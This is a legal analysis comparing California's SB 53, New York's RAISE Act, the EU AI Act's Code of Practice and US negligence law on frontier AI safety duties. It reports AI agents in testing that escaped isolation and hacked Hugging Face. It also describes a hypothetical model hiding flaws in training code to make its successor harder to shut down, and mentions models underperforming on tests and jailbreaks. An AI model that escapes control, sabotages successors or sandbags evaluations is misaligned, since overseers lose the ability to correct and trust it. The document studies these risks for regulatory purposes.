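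The legislature declares in the act's opening findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings explain why a legislature acted and don't impose duties, although a judge may consult them when the operative text is ambiguous. The act also preserves all duties that developers have under other laws, so the general duty of care in Section 1714 of the Civil Code still applies.

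### Does the definition of catastrophic risk create a duty of care?

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of three ways:

- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
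- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- it evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes the risk from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the act's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's advice on pathogens by pointing to a rival's chatbot that gives the same advice.

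The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated it, whether or not the defendant did. If courts read SB 53 the same way, a company could not exclude a danger from the act by declining to test for it. A material risk must be more than trivial, but how much more is unsettled. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths would surely qualify and a one-in-ten-billion chance probably would not, but developers will have to use their judgment about the large range in between.

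A risk can be material without being unreasonable. Whether a risk is material doesn't obviously depend on the cost of reducing it or the benefits of taking it, so a developer could admit that a risk is material and still argue that it is worth taking.

The act's text does not support Brookings's claim that the catastrophic-risk standard creates a duty of care. The definition only identifies a type of risk. Other sections require developers to describe how they deal with that risk and forbid them to mislead people about it. No section forbids developers to create such a risk or requires them to reduce it to a particular level, so knowingly taking a catastrophic risk would not by itself violate the act.

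A better argument for the claim relies on the definition of "frontier AI framework" as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A large developer has to implement its framework, and the penalty clause covers failure to publish a "compliant document". A court might therefore hold that a document with no real mitigation in it is not a framework. That would create a minimum standard, but one low enough for a mediocre framework to meet.

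### Best practices and honest statements

The first of the ten subjects a framework must cover is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". SB 1047 would have required developers to consider best practices, whereas SB 53 only requires them to describe their approach. A company could write that it follows half of a NIST publication and explain why it rejects the rest. A company that wrote that it ignores all outside standards might satisfy a literal reading, but the Attorney General could argue that it had not described an approach to incorporating them.

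The word "consensus" narrows the requirement further. In an industry with only a handful of companies, one prominent company's refusal to adopt a practice may be enough to show that there is no consensus on it.

SB 53 comes closest to a reasonable care standard in its rules on what developers say. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Neither rule covers a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so an honest but unreasonable statement is not exempt.

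For instance, a company might test its filters only in English, then announce that they stop nearly all requests for help with dangerous viruses. Researchers then get past the filters in Welsh and Zulu. The company's executives acted in good faith because they believed the claim, but a court would still have to decide whether a reasonable company would have made it after testing in one language. The company could have avoided that question by claiming less. The question is much like the one a court asks in a negligence case, but it concerns the evidence for a claim rather than the safety of the model.

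### The developer's framework as the measure of compliance

SB 1047 also relied on a document that the developer wrote, but a court could have asked whether the document was good enough and compared it with competitors' documents. Under SB 53, a court mainly has to decide whether the company followed its own framework.

No state agency can raise the standard. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting scheme instead of the state's. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model" and of the two kinds of developer every year and sends the legislature recommended changes. Neither can decide how much testing is enough, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the annual guidance that SB 1047 would have required.

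This approach largely answers the complaint that developers could not know what the law required. It also makes enforcement easier, because the Attorney General doesn't need expert witnesses to establish what a reasonable developer would have done. According to the act's findings, the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. They could have quietly stopped following those frameworks before SB 53 introduced a fine for doing so.

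SB 53 is stricter than a duty of care in one respect. A company that tries hard to follow its framework and fails has still violated the act, unless the framework requires only reasonable efforts. The good-faith exception covers statements but not the duty to comply with the framework. An honest effort would presumably reduce the fine, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

That strictness gives developers a reason to promise little. Suppose one company commits to having outside experts test every new model for a month, while another writes that it will "consider external input where appropriate". Both fall behind schedule on a launch and skip outside testing. The first has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million, while the second has probably complied, even though its model is no safer for the public. The first company's lawyers would probably suggest vaguer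 wording for its next framework.

A developer can also lower its standards later. The act requires the developer to justify a material change but sets no test for whether the justification is good. Because the developer has 30 days to publish the change, it could weaken a safeguard, release a model and tell the public three weeks afterwards. The act doesn't make clear whether the developer would have to follow the old, published version in the meantime.

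Some pressures discourage thin frameworks. Publication lets journalists, customers and employees compare frameworks, and a company that promises much less than its rivals may have to explain why. The ten subjects make it harder to leave out an awkward one. A thin framework could also hurt a company in a later negligence suit, where the question would be whether it had taken enough care.

Because the fine is small, companies have less reason to avoid making safety promises, but also less reason to keep them. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Few companies would rewrite a safety policy to promise less, or delay a valuable product, to avoid that. Repeated violations could cost more, but the act doesn't specify how to count them, so a month without promised monitoring might be one violation or thirty.

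### New York's RAISE Act before and after amendment

New York came closer to enacting SB 1047's approach. Its legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The act required a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model. It also banned any deployment that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, from specified causes. Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance.

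Unlike SB 1047, the New York text required the safeguards without mentioning reasonable care. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty for any violation, even without harm or imminent danger. In that respect the text was stricter than the final SB 1047.

It was also more specific about misuse, the subject of the objection that SB 1047's sponsors had found hardest to answer. Harm done by another person using the model would count against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it through a different design, better security or better safety protocols.

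Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The original was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, which was 19 March counting from her signature, so the ban on deployment may have been in force on paper for about a week. The amendment (S. 8828; New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the original article and replaces it with one modelled on SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

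| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk | Those in the developer's framework | Those in the developer's framework |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No provision | No provision |
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on training compute | More than $500 million annual revenue | More than $500 million annual revenue |
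| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Injunction under the act for breach of safety duties | Yes | No provision | No provision |

In a memorandum accompanying her signature, Hochul objected that the original version would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That criticism fits the ban on unreasonable risk, although the quoted sentence does not mention the ban. The amendment deleted the idea of unreasonable risk rather than making it more specific.

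The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the Attorney General extraordinary discretion to decide what counts as an "unreasonable risk". That overstates the power, because the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge. But a developer deciding whether to release a model couldn't have waited for a court decision, and might well have treated the Attorney General's opinion as the rule.

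Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the entire bill with California's text or veto it. She then negotiated a compromise with Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor.

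The compromise kept other requirements besides the 72-hour deadline. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one, so a vague framework is riskier in New York. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state.

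The office can make rules to implement the act and may add reporting and publication requirements, but the act doesn't clearly allow it to set a minimum level of safety. A bill in the New York State Senate, which is not law, would require the office to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. That would address the incentive to promise little, since no developer could promise less than the minimum.

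Illinois's SB 315 also copies the Californian model of a published framework, and adds audits.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

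The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53, but does not cite SB 53 itself. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under that law.

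The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. If those policies were part of its published framework, SB 53 would allow a fine for breaking them. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

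An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that California's suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law or created a public nuisance, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted after the filing.

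The Attorney General probably chose older laws because he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, while SB 53 offers him only fines for breaches of its safety provisions. The nuisance claim also restores some of the weighing of harm against benefit that unreasonable risk involves and SB 53 leaves out. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than good for society.

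OpenAI may not have had to report the attack under SB 53. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. That leaves the category for models that deceive their developer, and OpenAI could dispute both that the model deceived it and that catastrophic risk materially increased. The 2025 RAISE Act would have covered the attack more easily. Its safety incidents included a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

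Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI proposed amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security. Such an amendment would introduce specific safety measures that a developer could not leave out of its framework.

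### Federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also reserve a whole subject for federal regulation. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The act also pre-empts rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers that a city or county adopted in 2025 or later.

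President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that discouraged state regulation of AI and sought a uniform national policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) described the order as a threat to SB 53. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Pre-empting one requires an act of Congress or a federal regulation that Congress has authorised. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to leave AI unregulated while telling the states to do the same, and suggested SB 53 as a national standard.

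Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (March 2026) still described the states as acting in the absence of federal legislation. In an August statement, OpenAI suggested that Congress had not supplied a framework and that state laws could become the blueprint for one.

If a future federal statute displaced only state laws written specifically for AI, developers in California would no longer have to publish and follow a framework, but ordinary negligence law would still apply to them. A broader statute could displace negligence law as well.

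## What must be "state of the art" under the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice?

Unlike SB 53, the EU AI Act requires developers to reduce severe risks whether or not they have promised to. Article 55(1) places this duty on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces the article's four points.

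Point (a) requires a provider to evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Point (b) requires the provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Under point (c) it must track and report serious incidents, and under point (d) it must give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

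"State of the art" appears only in point (a), so it applies to how a provider evaluates its model. A provider that used obsolete tests would breach point (a) even if its model turned out to be harmless. On the wording alone, outdated filters would not breach either point if the provider used the best tests and the filters reduced the risk enough, though point (b) doesn't specify how much is enough.

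It is hard for a protocol to be both "standardised" and "state of the art". Torchio and Goodger (2025) wrote in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC could take up to three years to produce technical standards for the Act, while the best test for a newly discovered danger may be three months old. For some risks, a provider will therefore have to choose between an outdated standardised protocol and a current one that has not been standardised.

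The Act's wording is milder for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 8, these systems must meet the Act's requirements "taking into account" their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In German law, "state of the art" doesn't depend on general acceptance. Because Article 8 adds "generally acknowledged", it is closer to the lowest German level, the generally accepted rules of technology. The maker of the screening software can probably rely on methods that most specialists endorse. Article 55(1)(a) contains neither "taking into account" nor "generally acknowledged", so a court could infer that providers of the most powerful models must keep up with sound new methods before the whole field has settled on them.

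### Which risks are systemic?

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared these models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying each vehicle model built around them.

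High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so what counts as high-impact changes as the technology advances. A capability that one model has today may be common in two years, and the risk from it would then arguably no longer be systemic. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

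That presumption may soon cover far more models than the Code's drafters had in mind. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said they wrote for about 5 to 15 providers and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or to make clear that the duties concern only risks specific to the frontier.

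Unlike catastrophic risk in SB 53, systemic risk has no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The Code requires providers to assess four systemic risks for every model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

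Providers must also look for other systemic risks, using a longer list of examples that includes major accidents and threats to privacy.

### How the Code defines best practice, state of the art and appropriate

The final text of the Code appeared in July 2025. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues describe one way for a provider to meet its duties under Article 55(1). Three definitions in the glossary determine how demanding the chapter is.

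**Best practice** means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best for assessing and mitigating systemic risks at a given time.

**State of the art** is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

**Appropriate** means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art or even more innovative methods.

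Best practice resembles the German level of generally accepted rules, because a method qualifies when people in the field accept it. But German law requires acceptance by practitioners in general, while the Code requires it only among providers. If a dozen providers agree that a test is the best measure of cyberattack skills, that test is best practice, even if academic specialists consider it useless.

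Best practice can still be more demanding than industry custom, which is what firms usually do. A company might accept that a rival's method is the best but not use it because it's slow. It is hard to find out which methods companies accept as best. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from leading companies' public documents that are relevant to each safety measure in the Code's third draft. These passages are good evidence of companies' public commitments, but a company seldom writes down whose method it thinks is best.

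The Code's "state of the art" is at least as strict as the middle German level. It may reach into the strictest level, the state of science and technology, because it includes research. Suppose one laboratory publishes a method for detecting whether a model is deliberately underperforming in tests, and no company has tried it on a frontier model. The TeleTrusT guideline would exclude the method until it reached the market, but under the Code it may already be at the forefront of research. However, the Code's definition refers to research, governance "and" technology, so a provider could also read it as excluding a method that exists only in a paper.

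Read literally, the phrase "goes beyond best practice" would also exclude the best available method once every provider accepts it as the best, because it would then be best practice. A provider using that method would fall short of the state of the art even if nobody had invented anything better. A regulator would surely treat the best available method as sufficient. The recitals support this, since they call for interpreting the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

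Whether a measure is "appropriate" depends on whether it achieves its purpose rather than on how advanced it is, so the term doesn't correspond to any of the German levels. It is closer to the GDPR's "appropriate to the risk", though the Code's definition leaves out cost. The Code does require measures to be proportionate to the systemic risk, and it allows simpler forms of compliance for small companies.

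### Which duties must be state of the art?

| Duty | Standard in Article 55(1) | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Not mentioned | State of the art |
| Model evaluations in a full risk assessment | State of the art | At least state of the art |
| Modelling how a risk could lead to harm | "Assess" | At least state of the art |
| Estimating the probability and severity of harm | "Assess" | At least state of the art |
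| Risk scenarios, background research, monitoring after release | "Assess" | Appropriate |
| Safety mitigations | "Mitigate" | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust |
| Testing whether safety mitigations work | State of the art, as part of model evaluation | At least state of the art |
| Cybersecurity | Adequate | Adequate, with listed measures or equivalents |
| Decision to develop, release or use the model | Not mentioned | Risks acceptable under the provider's own criteria |

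The Code does not require every safeguard to be state of the art, although the European Commission (2025) summarises the chapter on its website as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art practices for managing systemic risks". Safety mitigations are the steps a provider takes to make a model less dangerous, such as removing hazardous material from the training data, filtering requests, training the model to refuse and giving access only to vetted users. Measure 5.1 requires these to be "appropriate", which includes being sufficiently robust against people who try to defeat them.

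There are good reasons to treat tests and safeguards differently. An outdated test can give false reassurance because it may miss abilities that a newer test would reveal, but an old safeguard may still work well. Keeping a computer off the internet, for example, is an old idea that still prevents many attacks.

A safeguard's robustness depends on how the provider releases the model. A filter on the provider's servers may be appropriate if people can use the model only through those servers, but it gives very little protection if the provider publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model without it. Measure 5.1 requires the provider to take its release strategy into account, and it mentions fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

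The Code also requires a provider to test its safeguards with at least state-of-the-art techniques. A provider can keep using a two-year-old filter, but it has to test whether the filter withstands current attacks.

### How recital (a) brings the state of the art back

Recital (a) of the Code limits the freedom that "appropriate" seems to give signatories, the companies that sign the Code. In it, they recognise that appropriate measures will "often" require them to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with something less advanced.

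Recitals help interpret a text's main provisions and don't usually create duties of their own. But this recital matters because "appropriate" is vague enough to need explaining. In practice, the state of the art becomes the normal expectation for mitigation, and a provider that wants to do less needs a convincing reason.

Suppose a company removes nearly all biology from its training data and trains a model that is excellent at programming. The model fails undergraduate biology questions, even after testers fine-tune it on textbooks. The company could plausibly claim to have ruled out the risk that the model helps build a biological weapon, and it would not need the most advanced biology filters. It could not make the same claim about cyberattacks, because the model is good at the skills an attacker needs.

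"Conclusively" is a very demanding standard, and few providers of frontier models will meet it for the risks that matter most. But a provider could argue from the word "often" that the recital allows for cases in which best practice is enough even though some risk remains. If the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, disagreed, it could ask for the provider's reasoning. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a justification for each best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer method they rely on.

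The recitals also discourage assuming that the newest method is the best. A provider that shows equal or better safety results with a more efficient method counts as advancing the state of the art. Precise methods also count, such as one that blocks help with biological weapons but preserves useful medical knowledge.

### The requirement that risks be acceptable

Commitment 4 adds the separate condition that a provider may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. State-of-the-art testing does not satisfy this condition by itself, just as reasonable care would not have satisfied SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk.

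Under the Code, the provider writes its own risk acceptance criteria into its framework, whereas under SB 1047 a court would have decided whether a risk was unreasonable. The Code's glossary does not define "acceptable", and it circularly defines the acceptance criteria as those a provider uses to decide whether risks are acceptable.

The Code does restrict how a provider writes its criteria. For each of the four risks on the Code's list, the provider must define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The provider must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide what risk is acceptable and justify why that method keeps risks acceptable.

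When it applies the criteria, the provider must include a safety margin that allows for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may have underestimated the model, as similar assessments have in the past. And people, or the model itself, may get around the safeguards. The Code does not specify the size of the margin or a formula for calculating it.

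If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It may also have to delay, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Providers choose their own risk tolerance and can still change it shortly before release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was too optimistic in thinking that writing the tolerance down in advance would prevent this (CSET, 2025). Providers may update their frameworks, and they need not confirm one until two weeks before a model goes on the market, so a company that disliked its test results could loosen a risk tier at that point. It would, however, have to record and explain the change and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

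Another part of the Code offers more protection against lax criteria by requiring the framework that contains them to be state of the art. If other companies would stop at a level of danger that one provider calls acceptable, the AI Office could argue that the provider's framework is not at the forefront of governance. This argument would be weaker if all the companies had equally lax criteria. CSET reported that recent assessments had found acceptable risk thresholds almost universally undefined.

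### Loss of control as an example

Suppose a company wants its new model to write much of the code for training the next one. Loss of control is on the Code's list, so the company has to assess that risk even if its staff think it is unlikely.

The company first writes a risk scenario in which the model hides a flaw in the training code that makes its successor harder to shut down. The company then gathers background information, such as published research and reports of incidents with similar models, and evaluates its own model. Testers instruct the version with the fewest safeguards to hide flaws in code and count how often the flaws get past the company's reviewers.

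These evaluations must be at least state of the art, as must elicitation, the Code's term for bringing out the model's full ability. Testers must minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by recognising the test and deliberately underperforming. They also need enough time, and the Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

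Next, the company models how a hidden flaw could lead to serious harm and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. It must use at least state-of-the-art methods for both the modelling and the estimate. The Code accepts a qualitative estimate, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", which may be all that anyone can honestly give for a risk with no historical record.

The company then compares its findings with its tiers. Suppose a model reaches a certain tier if it can get hidden flaws past reviewers in 20% of attempts, and the testers measured 12%. When outside experts tested the company's previous models, they got success rates about 50% higher than the company's own, which suggests a true figure nearer 18%. The company also plans an upgrade that will probably add a few percentage points. With a sensible safety margin, it should treat the model as having reached the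 tier.

Reaching a tier does not by itself prevent the company from proceeding. The framework must describe in advance which safeguards each tier requires. These might include a second model that checks every change to the code, limits on which files the model can edit, and human approval for changes to the most sensitive parts. The safeguards must be appropriate and sufficiently robust, in this case against the model itself. Recital (a) points to state-of-the-art safeguards, because the company could hardly claim that less advanced ones conclusively rule out loss of control. The company then tests whether the safeguards work and assesses the risk again.

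If the remaining risk is still not acceptable, the company may not use the model this way, even if nobody knows of a better safeguard. The strictest German level has the same effect, but the Code achieves it by requiring that the risk be acceptable, so how strict the Code is here depends on criteria that the company wrote.

The example also shows a weakness in the tiers. The Code requires providers to define tiers by capability and lets providers add propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. Capability is a sensible measure for weapons, because somebody will eventually try to misuse any model that can help design one. For loss of control, however, a model that could sabotage its successor is dangerous mainly if it has a propensity to do so. Tiers based on capability alone can therefore group a trustworthy model with an equally capable but untrustworthy one. This errs on the side of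 caution, and capability is easier to measure than propensity, but the provider still has to judge the model's propensities when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

If the company releases the model, it must give the AI Office a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. An obvious condition to list would be evidence that the model can recognise the company's tests.

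### How the wording changed between drafts

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the whole Code, which went through three drafts before the final version. According to the European Commission, the process had more than 1,400 participants and received over 1,600 written submissions.

The second draft, from December 2024, referred to the state of the art in general terms. Its recitals called for risk management that "builds on" state-of-the-art measures. It also contained key performance indicators, specific things a company could count or document to show compliance.

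The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved from rules to standards, dropping the indicators because several were vulnerable to "specification gaming", where a company hits the target without achieving its purpose. One had measured elicitation by the engineering hours spent on it. The drafters thought this unsuitable for the size and structure of many providers. They also thought it insufficient, and a company could indeed spend a thousand hours on bad tests.

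The second draft required companies to define their tiers on a fixed scale so that providers could be compared. The drafters removed this requirement from the third draft because it conflicted with the freedom to define tiers in different ways. The change makes it harder to see whether one company tolerates more danger than another.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was stricter about safeguards than the final Code. Its summary of commitments required safety mitigations to be "proportionate and state-of-the-art". Security mitigations also had to be state of the art and meet at least RAND's SL3, a security level that the draft associated with well-resourced non-state attackers. The final Code only requires safety mitigations to be appropriate. For security, the provider sets its own goal and must take the specific measures listed in the Code, such as encrypting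 the model's weights, or equivalent ones.

Over the same period, some assessment requirements became stricter. Risk modelling was optional in the third draft but must now be at least state of the art. The third draft required providers to improve their framework over time by taking the state of the art into account, while the final Code requires it to be state of the art from the start. The Code therefore now applies "state of the art" more to assessing risks and less to reducing them.

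The definition of the term changed too. The third draft's notes describe a definition that took account of industry consensus and AI Office guidance. The final version mentions neither and places the state of the art beyond what providers accept. This makes the standard less dependent on the companies but gives them less help in working out what it requires.

The drafters do not explain in their closing statement why they relaxed the wording on mitigation, though they mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". One likely constraint is that the Code cannot add to the Act. The Commission describes the Code as guidance that neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones, and Article 55(1)(b) requires mitigation without mentioning the state of the art. Torchio and Goodger report that some experts thought the Code overstretched the Act. This can't be the whole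 explanation, though, because the drafters made the risk modelling requirement stricter even though the Act does not mention the state of the art there either.

The requirements for acceptance criteria also became looser. The third draft required the criteria to align with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies, or with any AI Office guidance. It also required at least one tier at which the provider would consider the risk unacceptable, particularly without adequate safeguards. The final text requires only a tier that the model has not reached.

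Public criticism mostly concerned other parts of the Code. According to Torchio and Goodger, industry, especially foreign companies, strongly opposed strict measures on copyright and risk. Civil society groups objected that the second draft classed some dangers, including several threats to fundamental rights, only as "additional risks for consideration". They also thought the final Code left providers too much leeway in shaping their own compliance, a complaint that applies directly to the acceptance criteria. CSET judged that the chapter went far beyond current industry practice. Both views are reasonable, since the Code calls for much more testing and documentation than companies had been doing but still lets them decide how much risk to accept.

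The final text of the Code requires signatories to assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Torchio and Goodger's further criticism, that the Code removed safeguards against systemic risk during development, is therefore wrong about that text. But they were right that the AI Office need not receive the full report on a model until it goes on the market. The company in the example could let its model write training code for months before the AI Office saw its reasons for thinking this was safe.

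## How would an American court decide whether a developer took reasonable care?

SB 53 left ordinary negligence law in place, so a person harmed by a frontier model can still sue its developer for negligence in California. No American court appears to have decided yet what reasonable care requires of a company that trains or tests such a model. A judge would have to start from much older cases, including well-known ones involving boats.

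The judge decides whether the developer owed the injured person a duty, and a jury usually decides whether the developer breached it. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law that state courts may adopt or ignore, judges should presume a duty and leave foreseeability out of that question. Iowa's courts adopted this approach in 2009, according to Smith (2023). California judges start from a similar presumption under Section 1714 of the Civil Code, but they consider foreseeability in general terms before making an exception. The parties would therefore argue mostly about breach.

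### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly to blame for its sinking because the barge had been left unattended. The barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor in January 1944 after men from a tug had adjusted its lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with a cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before. If he had been on board, he would have noticed the leak, and two nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat with their pumps.

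Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L.

Hand put no figures into his formula. He observed that the danger grows when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, and that an attendant must be able to go ashore at times. He held only that, in a busy wartime harbour, the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. The owner therefore recovered two thirds of the loss from the sinking instead of all of it.

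Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P has to stand for the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on extra testing and monitoring before a release to reduce the chance of a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. The developer should spend the money if doing so lowers the probability of disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points, because $50 million is 0.05% of $100 billion.

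| Expert's estimate of the cut in probability | Expected harm avoided | Is the $50 million precaution due? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $1 million | No |
| 0.05% | $50 million | Break-even |
| 1% | $1 billion | Yes |

Experts on catastrophic AI risk could easily disagree this much, and the jury can't solve the problem by averaging their estimates, because the result depends on which average it uses. The ordinary average of 0.001% and 1% is about 0.5%, which makes the precaution worth $500 million. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for probabilities that span several orders of magnitude, is about 0.03%. At that probability the precaution is worth about $32 million, and the developer could leave it out.

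The burden of proof doesn't clearly settle the matter either. Suppose the jurors think it 60% likely that the low estimate is right and 40% likely that the high one is. The developer would argue that the claimant has failed to prove the danger. The claimant would answer that a reasonable developer, hearing both experts before the release, would have seen a 40% chance that a $50 million precaution was worth $1 billion, and would have paid for it. The claimant's argument seems better, because reasonable care concerns how to act before anyone knows which expert is right. But a juror who followed the usual instruction on proof could still find for the developer.

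A judge might keep the figures from the jury. Judges in California and federal courts can exclude speculative expert opinions. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so both estimates would rest on analogies and on guesses about how a disaster might unfold. California's standard jury instruction on negligence refers to what a reasonably careful person would do in the same situation and contains no formula. Jurors would still hear about the developer's test results, its staff's warnings and the cost of the missing precaution.

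Claimants can make the calculation easier by choosing which omitted precaution to focus on. If a $1 million alarm would have provided most of the benefit of the $50 million programme, a good lawyer will argue only that the developer should have installed the alarm. The developer will try to enlarge the burden by including the losses from delay, to itself and to people who would have benefited from the model sooner.

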